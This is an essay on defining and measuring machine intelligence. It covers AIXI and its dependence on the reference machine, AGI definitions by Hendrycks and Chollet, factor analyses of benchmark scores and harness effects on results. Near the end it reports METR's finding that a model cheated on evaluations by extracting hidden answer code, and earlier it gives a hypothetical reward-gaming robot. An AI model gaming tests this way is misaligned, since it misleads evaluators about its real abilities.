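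We can also make AIXI score close to the bottom, in two ways. One is to keep the measure fixed and build AIXI on a different machine. Some computable policy does almost as badly as possible on the fixed measure, for example by copying the early moves of an agent that tries to minimise its reward, and we can choose a machine that makes AIXI dogmatic about that policy. The other is to keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. We find AIXI's first action, then put nearly all the weight on an environment in which that action leads to hell and every other first action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores almost 0, and an agent that starts with any other action scores almost 1.

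Leike and Hutter use a similar environment, with a weight of 0.999, to show how strange the scale itself can become. One first action leads to heaven and the other to hell. An agent that goes to heaven scores above 0.999, and one that goes to hell scores below 0.001. No deterministic policy scores in between, however well or badly it does in all the other environments. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that this gap exists only for agents that don't act at random. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its first action scores about 0.5, which is hardly a reason to call it moderately intelligent.

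Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This result doesn't depend on the weights, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI either, because Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing. Suppose policy Q did at least as well as policy P in every environment and better in at least one. Then P and Q would act differently in some situation. An environment could lead both of them into that situation, then give P the maximum reward forever and Q none. P would do better there, which contradicts the assumption.

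Another of their machines brings back the no-free-lunch problem, which weighting by simplicity avoids on some machines. The problem arises for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of turns, say 100, and has two possible actions on each. Every program for this machine starts with 100 extra bits, which determine whether to swap the agent's two actions on each turn. All patterns of swaps are equally likely, so every policy has the same expected reward and gets the same score.

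### Why prediction is different

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of machine, but this is often harmless. If a 40-bit program lets one machine imitate another, a sequence's complexity on the first machine is at most 40 bits greater than on the second. In Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, on which AIXI relies, the number of mistakes on a computable sequence is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine therefore raises this maximum by only a limited amount, which hardly matters over millions of predictions.

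The Legg-Hutter measure uses complexity as an exponent, so a 40-bit difference in an environment's complexity changes its weight by a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. That could easily reverse a ranking, since a two-bit difference was enough to do so for agents A and B.

Agents also learn differently from predictors, because their actions affect what they observe. A weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever she predicts, so her mistakes eventually reveal a bad starting assumption. But a gambler who never tries the second slot machine never finds out what it pays. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may learn nothing about better actions. Some mistakes are also permanent, and an agent that cares more about early rewards gives up too much if it explores for long.

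So the definition only partly shares the strength of Turing's. Every universal Turing machine can run the same programs, so everyone will agree about which environments are computable. But people may still give those environments different weights, which can change the score.

### Replies

One could object that the bad machines are contrived and that we should use a natural one. Nobody would choose a programming language whose shortest programs describe slot machines that lead to hell. Legg and Joel Veness had to choose a machine when they turned the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They chose a very simple one, but noted that no universal machine is standard and that the choice matters for agents of limited ability.

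Markus Müller tried to find natural machines mathematically. He considered giving a machine random programs until it happens to imitate another machine, then doing the same with that one, and so on. Machines that are easy to imitate would come up more often. If the proportion of the time spent on each machine approached a fixed value, that value would measure the machine's naturalness, much as Google's PageRank scores a web page by how often someone clicking links at random would reach it. But Müller found that no stable set of proportions exists. Leike and Hutter call the attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful".

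Other proposals make the choice of reference machine easier to discuss without settling it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a way to encode descriptions, and that it is easier to argue about which encoding is natural. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) suggests using the physical universe as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest device that can compute it. This is less arbitrary, but it ties the measure to our universe, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted it to cover every computable one. The same work reports that Solomonoff found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information. He thought a subjective starting point was desirable.

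We could also accept only machines that can imitate a chosen reference machine with a short program, and that the reference machine can imitate with a short program. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. A limit on program length strict enough to exclude the dogmatic machine would also probably exclude many reasonable ones. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a dogmatic machine that makes disobedience look worth less than 0.001 needs a program of only about 10 bits to imitate the ordinary machine. The ordinary machine needs a longer program to imitate the dogmatic one, but most of the extra length describes the policy, and "do nothing" has a very short description.

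Another option is to make AIXI explore more. Tor Lattimore designed a variant that does this, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. However, it explores even when it knows that its actions are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. "Best possible" also means the best from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent that falls into a pit with no exit still meets the standard, because it can do no better from there. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes that bad priors can stop AIXI from learning to act well, and that exploration helps. One method is to pick a hypothesis at random, according to how probable it is, and act as if it were true. This may well make a better agent, but the Legg-Hutter score will still depend on the machine.

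### Do complicated environments count?

Samuel Alexander (2019) objects in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. The first claim is true, because there are infinitely many environments and only finitely many programs of 100 bits or fewer. The second needs more argument. An environment of 101 bits has a weight of only 2⁻¹⁰¹, but a huge number of environments may be that complex, so we have to add up their weights.

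Suppose every program in a language describes a different environment and starts with a header that gives the length of the rest. In one standard code, a program with a 100-bit body needs an 11-bit header, so each such program has weight 2⁻¹¹¹. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, and their total weight is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹¹¹ = 1/2,048. Programs with 101-bit bodies have the same total weight, as do those with 102-bit bodies. All the programs longer than 100 bits together have about 14% of the total weight, which could easily decide which of two capable agents is ahead.

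How much weight complicated environments get depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Leike and Hutter's machine that swaps actions has no programs of 100 bits or fewer, so environments that need longer programs get all the weight. Samuel Alexander is right that the measure favours simple environments, but environments more complex than 100 bits can still matter.

Every choice of weights has the same underlying problem, because if infinitely many positive weights have a finite sum, some finite list of environments has nearly all of the total. Samuel Alexander avoids weights by holding an election, in which each environment votes for whichever of two agents earned more reward there. Kenneth Arrow proved that with finitely many voters, any voting method that meets a few modest conditions makes one voter a dictator. With infinitely many voters, some methods meet these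 conditions without a dictator, and they can ignore any finite group of environments. But logicians have proved that these methods exist and that nobody can specify one. Different methods may also rank the same agents differently, just as different choices of machine can.

### AIXI as a relative theory

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which makes sense only once we have chosen a machine. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to goals other than collecting rewards, and gives conditions under which a best policy still exists. Because AIXI is not computable, it is not part of any environment it considers, so it can't reason about itself as part of the world or about another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a theory for agents that can.

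In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, still regard AIXI as the best-understood upper limit of machine intelligence. They admit that the theory doesn't yet provide a way to build practical systems, and compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a design for a modern engine. They also say that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and that the remedy may be to train systems on as much data as possible from sources that interest us.

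That is probably good advice for engineers, but it gives up on a measure that is neutral between environments. Two people who choose different machines can both apply the Legg-Hutter formula correctly and still disagree about which of two agents is more intelligent. To settle the disagreement, they would have to decide which environments they care about, just as they would with the crow and the dog.

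## Can intelligence be defined by human abilities or by speed of learning?

If we have to decide which environments we care about, the obvious candidates are the ones people can handle. Psychologists have tested human abilities for more than a century, so they already have a long list of tasks. We could also measure how fast a system acquires skills instead of how skilled it is. Both approaches are narrower than the Legg-Hutter measure, and researchers have used both to define artificial general intelligence (AGI).

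### Scoring machines against an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its list of those abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed this theory by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. For example, people who can repeat a long string of digits can usually also repeat a long list of words, so the two tests probably depend on a shared ability.

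One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities and base ten components on the rest. These are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each component is worth 10% of the total, and they divide that 10% among narrower abilities. Reasoning, for instance, includes 2% for understanding other people's beliefs. One question is whether a shopper who picks up a can of mouldy crisps and heads for the till is likely to know about the mould.

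GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, then new, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 7 of the 10 points for reasoning, but none for storing long-term memories. One memory task is to summarise the end of a draft novel that the user showed the system the day before. Users can partly hide this weakness by pasting everything relevant into each conversation, but that gets harder as material builds up over days or weeks. By August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had not added newer models to the scores on their website.

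Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can be misleading. A system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything new, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. They also compare a mind to an engine, which one bad part can hold back however good the others are. If that comparison is right, adding up the scores seems to be the wrong method. Multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because one of its scores is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines a range of averages that penalise unevenness to different degrees, and arrives at about 24%. Depending on the method, the same ten scores can therefore put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI, about a quarter of the way, or at zero.

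*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed without any AI system in mind, from later choices about how to adapt the tests to machines and how to weight and combine the results. The list of abilities therefore has much better support than the total score. The standard of "a well-educated adult" is also more demanding than it sounds, because a score of 100% requires mastery of every component, which many people with degrees don't have. The sample tasks are in English, so a professor in Seoul who spoke only Korean would lose marks.

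### Skill and practice

A high score on a fixed list of tasks may only show that someone has practised them. A student who has memorised the answers to last year's exam can beat a better student who has never seen it. To allow for this, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that a system's intelligence is its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems on puzzles Chollet designed, still uses this definition.

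The scope is the set of tasks we are interested in, such as board games or everything an office worker does. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, whether innate or built in. Experience is the relevant information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test demands beyond what practice could supply. For a driving test, it is low on the streets where you had your lessons and higher in a country that drives on the other side of the road.

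In simplified form, a system that reaches the required level of skill on a task scores

*G*/(*P* + *E*),

where *G* is the generalisation difficulty, *P* the priors and *E* the experience. We then average over the tasks in the scope, with more weight on those we value more. Chollet expresses all three quantities as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. If *G* is 0.8, for example, then four-fifths of that program is missing from the shortest program that could deal with the practice material.

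Suppose Ana and Ben learn a new card game, and both end up winning 60% of their games against the same opponent. Both have a *G* of 0.8 and a *P* of 0.1. Ana learned in a few evenings, so her experience is only 0.3, while Ben played for months and his is 1.5. (Experience can exceed 1 because a lesson counts again each time it is repeated to a learner who hadn't absorbed it.) Ana scores 0.8/(0.1 + 0.3) = 2 and Ben scores 0.8/(0.1 + 1.5) = 0.5, so by this measure Ana is four times as intelligent, although they play equally well. A program with the winning strategy built in would also score lower than Ana, because its priors would be so large. As ARC Prize puts it, developers can "buy" skill with unlimited priors or training data.

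Chollet can agree with Legg and Hutter that a rat as capable as a person would be no more intelligent for having a smaller brain, because he measures information, not brain tissue. But he would want to know how much practice the rat had needed.

One difficulty is deciding when to start measuring. If we start after Ana and Ben have finished practising, both already know how to play, so their priors are equally large and they get the same score. With people we can start at birth, though they have already inherited a great deal from evolution. A language model has read a large part of the internet before anyone uses it. It is a very slow learner of English if we start before this training, but if we start afterwards it may look like a quick learner of whatever we teach it next. Like the Legg-Hutter measure, Chollet's formula depends on Kolmogorov complexity, so researchers can't calculate it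 exactly and must rely on tests such as his puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

Learning may also be only part of intelligence. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form most new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, and could hardly learn any new facts. But he still scored above average on an IQ test, and he could follow a conversation and solve puzzles, so it would be strange to say that the operation had removed most of his intelligence. Chollet could reply that Molaison still adapted quickly to problems that took only a few minutes. That seems right, but then how intelligent Molaison was by Chollet's definition depends on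 whether the scope includes tasks that take a week.

### LeCun and Hassabis on "general" intelligence

Hendrycks and Chollet both take humans as their model of general intelligence. In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He said, for example, that people play chess badly compared with computers because they can't search through and remember nearly as many positions.

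Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that human brains are approximate Turing machines, which in theory can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was also more struck that people had invented chess, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, than by their limits at playing it.

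LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al.), which argues that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have so little time, memory and attention that they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A simple example confirms that the fraction is tiny. A list of ten yes-or-no facts can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 forms, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, more than 10³⁰⁸, that give a yes or no answer to each form. Someone who learned a new rule every second for a century would learn about three billion.

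But almost all of these rules are long tables with no pattern, and no machine we could build would learn more than a tiny fraction of them either. By this standard everything is specialised, and we would need another word for the difference between a person and a pocket calculator. Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. A home computer from 1980 could also run any program given enough time and memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. People usually mean something between these extremes, and the two sides seem to disagree more about the word than about what brains can do.

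Goldfeder and colleagues also ask whether Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess. They conclude that he is good only by human standards, since it is no longer hard to write a program that plays much better. This is good evidence that human chess is far from the best possible, but being general is different from being excellent. A handyman who can mend a roof, a tap and a tractor has general skills, even though he may be worse at each job than a specialist.

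### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition that can serve as a goal for the whole field of AI. They require that the goal be feasible, that the definition be internally consistent, and that people be able to assess their progress towards the goal.

They judge that most of the popular definitions fail. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They call Hendrycks's and Chollet's definitions inconsistent, because human abilities are not really general. OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", appears twice in their table of verdicts. In one row, where they credit the wording to a different paper, it fails on consistency because paid work is only one type of task. In the other, it fails on assessment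 because evaluators would need an ever-growing set of tests. The two verdicts are compatible, since they explain that a definition can have several faults and that they mention only one for each. But the difference suggests that they chose which fault to mention fairly arbitrarily.

Some of the verdicts also seem too harsh. A measure of intelligence could be sound even if no real system could get the top score, just as the Kelvin scale works even though nothing can be cooled to absolute zero. It also isn't inconsistent to call something general when it has limits, since a general hospital doesn't treat horses. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they set the goal of a field, because researchers who think that humans are fully general may aim only to imitate them. That is a good reason to choose a different name, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with the tests that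 Hendrycks and colleagues propose under the old one.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast the system learns new tasks. They favor building specialists, which they expect to be the best systems, because a system that spreads its resources over unrelated tasks usually does worse at each. For example, Google DeepMind built AlphaFold only to predict the shapes of proteins.

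This replacement definition has trouble with the paper's own tests. Taken literally, it isn't feasible, because any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can exceed humans at it. Changing "exceed" to "match or exceed" would solve this. The definition is consistent in that it doesn't claim to be general. But a single system that could learn to outdo people at everything they do would be far more general than any person, which is an odd thing to propose in an argument for specialisation.

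Assessment is the most serious problem. Goldfeder and colleagues include only the non-human tasks that have "utility", which they admit they haven't defined. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible definitions, and say that the choice makes little difference to their argument, but it can greatly change the results. Suppose system X learns to design drugs in 1 day and to predict earthquakes in 30, while system Y takes 30 days for drugs and 1 for earthquakes. If drugs have 80% of the weight, X averages 6.8 days and Y averages 24.2. If earthquakes have 80%, the averages are reversed.

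Speed of learning is also hard to measure. A company can halve the number of days a system takes to learn a task by using twice as many computers, and a system that can already do a task without the testers realising will seem to learn it instantly. Chollet's definition includes priors, experience and generalisation difficulty to deal with such problems. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is most similar to his, and they would probably need to adopt more of it.

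### Grading definitions and splitting the word

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, tries to make such comparisons more systematic by grading six definitions on Carnap's four tests: similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. He wants a definition that gives "more intelligent" the same meaning whether we compare two people or a person and a machine.

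One definition of intelligence is whatever IQ tests measure. Chen considers it exact, and it has been very fruitful in psychology. But it does badly on similarity, because babies, dogs and people who can't read would have no intelligence. It may also be much less fruitful for machines, whose training data may include material similar to the test. Defining intelligence as the ability to solve complex problems does better on simplicity and fits the way AI researchers use benchmarks, but nobody has said exactly what makes a problem complex. Chen also imagines an ordinary person inside an immensely strong and precise robot. The person can now solve many more problems, but doesn't seem any more intelligent.

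Another candidate is the ability to maximise reward. Chen objects that a laundry robot rewarded for washing clothes might dirty clean ones to wash them again. He thinks definitions based on prediction do best, but that they don't explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour. He therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from those predictions.

Chen's approach is useful because it shows the strengths and weaknesses of each definition, but it can't settle which is best because Carnap gave no exact rule for weighing one test against another. Someone who cares more about exactness than Chen does could reasonably prefer IQ scores for comparing adults. Chen's own definition also needs a way to exclude the robot's strength, because the person inside could benefit from predictions that would be useless to anyone weaker.

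An alternative is to separate two concepts of intelligence, as Carnap did with probability. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) distinguishes synchronic capability, which is what a system can do now, from diachronic capability, which is its ability to become competent at new things. A language model that can no longer learn may have a lot of synchronic capability but no diachronic capability. This distinction would remove much of the conflict between Hendrycks and Chollet, because Hendrycks's test mostly measures present ability and Chollet's definition is about learning.

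Hendrycks and colleagues also separate AGI from several types of AI that people confuse with it. "Pandemic AI" could create a new infectious disease, "Recursive AI" could do all of AI research without human help, and "Replacement AI" could do almost every job better and more cheaply than people. They point out that some of these could arrive before AGI and others after it. A government worried about pandemics should therefore test for Pandemic AI directly, and would learn little from an argument about whether the system is generally intelligent. Separate terms seem clearly better for such decisions, but they would be less helpful to someone who wants to know why a system good at one thing is often good at others.

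### Minds unlike ours

These definitions also differ in how they treat minds very unlike ours. Ng cites research showing that pigeons can learn to recognise breast cancer in images of tissue. After 15 to 30 days of training, a single bird could be right up to 95% of the time, and four birds together were about as good as specialist doctors. On Hendrycks's test, a pigeon would get a few points for vision and almost nothing else. That is reasonable for a test of whether an AI can match an educated adult, but a low score can mean that a mind is weak or only that it is different. Even a very clever alien that communicated by smell might do badly, because smell is not one of the ten components.

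The definition of superhuman adaptable intelligence has the same problem, because a system has to outdo humans at every human task to qualify. An alien scientist with no sense of hearing could make every discovery humans have made and still not qualify because it couldn't learn to sing.

Ng defines intelligence far more openly, as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more that a chosen set of judges can't tell apart from the originals. The definition applies to one concept at a time, so a pigeon can be more intelligent than a person at reading tissue slides and less intelligent at everything else the person does. The definition is fair to minds unlike ours, partly because it excludes so little. Ng accepts that a species expresses intelligence when it reproduces, since it produces more examples of itself. A photocopier would presumably also count as highly intelligent about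 printed pages.

Chollet's definition is probably the best of these for the pigeon. The bird has no medical knowledge and nothing in its evolution prepared it for looking at tumours, so it deserves a lot of credit for learning the task in a few weeks. His puzzles are less suitable for a pigeon, because he designed them for solvers who start with roughly the knowledge people are born with, such as the idea that a shape is a single object. The formula could account for a mind that started with different ideas, if we knew what they were. We would still have to choose the tasks, and we may not recognise all the problems a very different mind is good at solving.

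## Does intelligence behave like a single quantity when it is measured?

The choice of tasks would matter much less if the same minds scored highest whichever tasks we chose. This is roughly true of people. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. Someone with a large vocabulary is also likely to be better than average at arithmetic and at puzzles with shapes. Spearman inferred that one general ability, *g*, contributes to all the scores. Psychologists have since found similar correlations across many populations and sets of tests, and AI researchers now find them in language models.

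### One table, three explanations

Suppose a large group of people take three tests. They solve arithmetic problems written out in words, follow written directions on a map, and work out how many boxes will fit in a van. Their scores have these correlations:

| | Word problems | Map directions | Boxes in a van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Map directions | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
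| Boxes in a van | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first factor is a single score for each person that captures as much as possible of how people differ across all three tests. Here we get it by putting the tests on the same scale and adding up each person's results. This score would capture a third of the variance (a measure of how widely the results are spread) if the tests were unrelated, and all of it if they matched perfectly. In this table it captures (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or two-thirds. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40–60% as the usual figure for human tests.

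Spearman's explanation fits the table if half the variance in each test comes from *g* and half from things that matter only for that test. But in 1916 Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, pointed out that overlap between tests can produce the same correlations without *g*. Suppose reading, calculation and spatial sense are three unrelated skills. Word problems need reading and calculation, map directions need reading and spatial sense, and the boxes need calculation and spatial sense. Any two tests then share one of their two skills, so they correlate at 0.5, although no skill is common to all three. The first factor is now a person's total across the three skills, which helps predict how they will do but isn't a further ability that causes the results.

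In 2006, Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a third explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow. For instance, a child who reads well learns more from a maths book. If two skills start out uncorrelated, and each then gains half the other's starting level, their correlation becomes 0.8.

Correlations alone can't tell us which explanation is right. We could instead teach some children to read better and test their arithmetic a year later. Thomson would expect gains only on tests that involve reading, while on the mutualist view the gains should gradually spread to other tests. The best evidence for *g* is that independently designed sets of tests produce first factors that correlate above 0.95, and that *g* predicts success at school and at work. But Thomson could expect this too, as long as each set is broad enough to draw on most of the same skills. Krakauer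 therefore distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain it. Psychologists have established that the pattern exists but still argue about whether there is such a capacity.

### Factor analyses of AI models

AI researchers run the same analysis on models instead of people, using benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) instead of mental tests. Krakauer collected published scores for major models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used data from the same leaderboard, so its result and Zhu's are not independent. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large sample of models on 19 types of puzzle.

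| Study | Models | Tests | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 6.6%, separating school arithmetic and coding from harder maths and science; not statistically significant |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% | None kept |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | None kept |
| Kearns | Large sample | 19 | 72% of shared variance | 16% of shared variance, strongest on some harder puzzles, such as tracking shuffled objects |

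Kearns's percentages exclude variance specific to a single test, while the others are shares of the total variance. Zhu's sample of 96 counts some models more than once, at different settings.

Researchers agree much less about how many smaller factors there are. A common rule is to keep a factor only if it is larger than random numbers would produce in a table of the same size. Krakauer and Zhu kept one factor by this rule, and Kearns kept five. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the first factor explains almost 70% of the variance and that up to three factors pass the test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors in 60 models and 44 tests, and Zhu attributes this partly to a different rule. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, models that score high on a borderline second factor tend to be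 good at long tasks that require them to act on their own, and bad at vision and maths. Krakauer's analysis covered only 19 models, so a modest second factor would be hard to detect.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities. When he subtracted it from the scores, seven of the ten correlations became negative, and the average was −0.24. But the subtraction would produce about this result even if there were no trade-offs. The five tests had nearly equal weight in the factor, so removing it is like scoring each model relative to its own average. A model's higher scores must then be offset by lower ones, and with five tests the correlations will average about −1/4.

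Tests still disagree a good deal even when they share a strong first factor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with that correlation will rank a random pair of models in opposite orders almost a quarter of the time.

### Release dates, size and training

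Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose one model from 2023 scores 30 on maths and 40 on coding, and another scores 40 on maths and 30 on coding. One model from 2025 scores 70 on maths and 80 on coding, and another scores 80 on maths and 70 on coding. In each year the model that is better at maths is worse at coding, but across all four models the correlation is 0.88 because the newer models are better at both.

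Researchers can allow for this by comparing each model's scores with those predicted from its release date. When Krakauer did so, the first factor fell from 90% to 77% of the variance, and all the correlations stayed positive. Zhu found a drop from 74.5% to 59.6% of the shared variance, but the true change could be anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 points. Release dates therefore probably explain only part of the factor. They also reflect real improvement in the models.

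Model size is another possible explanation, because larger models do better on most tests. A larger library has answers to more questions about history, cookery and law, but that doesn't mean it has a general ability. When Kearns allowed for the number of adjustable values in each model, the average correlation between puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In a fuller analysis, he also rescaled the scores to allow for lucky guesses and the ceiling at 100%, and replaced the dominant factor with two large ones, which had 41% and 36% of the shared variance. He credits this to separating size from ability, but rescaling alone gave shares of 41% and 37%, so it probably explains most of the change. When Zhu rescaled different data in a similar way, the first factor's share rose.

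Most language models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks. This could produce a general factor, much as a national curriculum makes pupils at good schools better at both French and chemistry. A better test would be whether the factor still appears among systems with very different designs and training.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

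Many people now follow AI progress through a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes how it combines 41 benchmarks, so that we can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For example, an ARC-AGI benchmark has a difficulty of 145.4 and an *a* of 0.21, so models at 140, 145 and 150 should score about 25%, 48% and 72%. Epoch estimates all these values together from the scores, then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

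The formula assumes that a model with a higher index can be expected to do better on every benchmark, and any exception counts as noise. A model that is excellent at maths and poor at vision could therefore get the same index as one with the opposite strengths, although a hospital that wants help with X-rays should prefer the one that is better at vision. Epoch also publishes separate scores for maths and software engineering, which helps with this problem.

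The size of the steps on Epoch's index also depends on assumptions. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The Celsius scale also started with two fixed points, but Kelvin later used a theory of heat to define equal steps of temperature. Epoch has only the shape of its curve to set the gaps between models, and another curve could fit the same ranking with different gaps.

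The index can still be useful for prediction. Zhu hid four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, one at a time, and predicted the scores on each from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average explained 77% of the variance. Three factors explained 81%, but that advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. One number therefore captures most of what distinguishes current models, but probably not everything.

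A strong first factor doesn't show that each model's abilities are even. Factor analysis works on differences between models, so it can't detect a weakness they all share. If every model had GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories, a memory test would add nothing to the analysis, and the first factor would look just as strong. Yet a person with the same maths scores who couldn't remember yesterday would seem very unusual.

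### One model, several scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, two very different scores on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

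The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best score on the Standard harness. Roughly, the Provider Adapter lets the model keep its full memory of earlier work, while the Standard harness leaves it only the notes it made. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many people nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness.

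Both of Astra's scores are correct, because they describe different systems. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. By Legg and Hutter's definition, the two systems are different agents, and nothing in the definition determines which one should be called "GPT-6 Astra".

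In the other case, the evaluators had to decide what counted as success. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon". A model has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

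When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, it estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval as wide as 13 to 11,400 hours because this removed all the data for several long tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

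The most informative figure depends on the question. A customer who wants working software gets nothing from a stolen answer, so for her the attempt is a failure. Someone worried about what the model could do to a badly protected computer should take the cheating seriously as a sign of skill. But no scoring rule can show whether a model that cheated on a task could have done it honestly.

### Worn-out tests and split concepts

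When almost every model gets nearly full marks on a test, the test no longer separates them well, and a single ability can look like two. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, each with random errors that have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the tests will correlate at 0.99. Once the true scores bunch together near the top, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation falls to 0.5, although the tests still measure the same ability.

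Krakauer found that the first factor explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among those from the next six months. He attributes the fall to developers specialising in different things. That may be right, but each group had only seven models. Average scores had also risen from 59% to 80%, so part of the explanation could be that the tests had become too easy.

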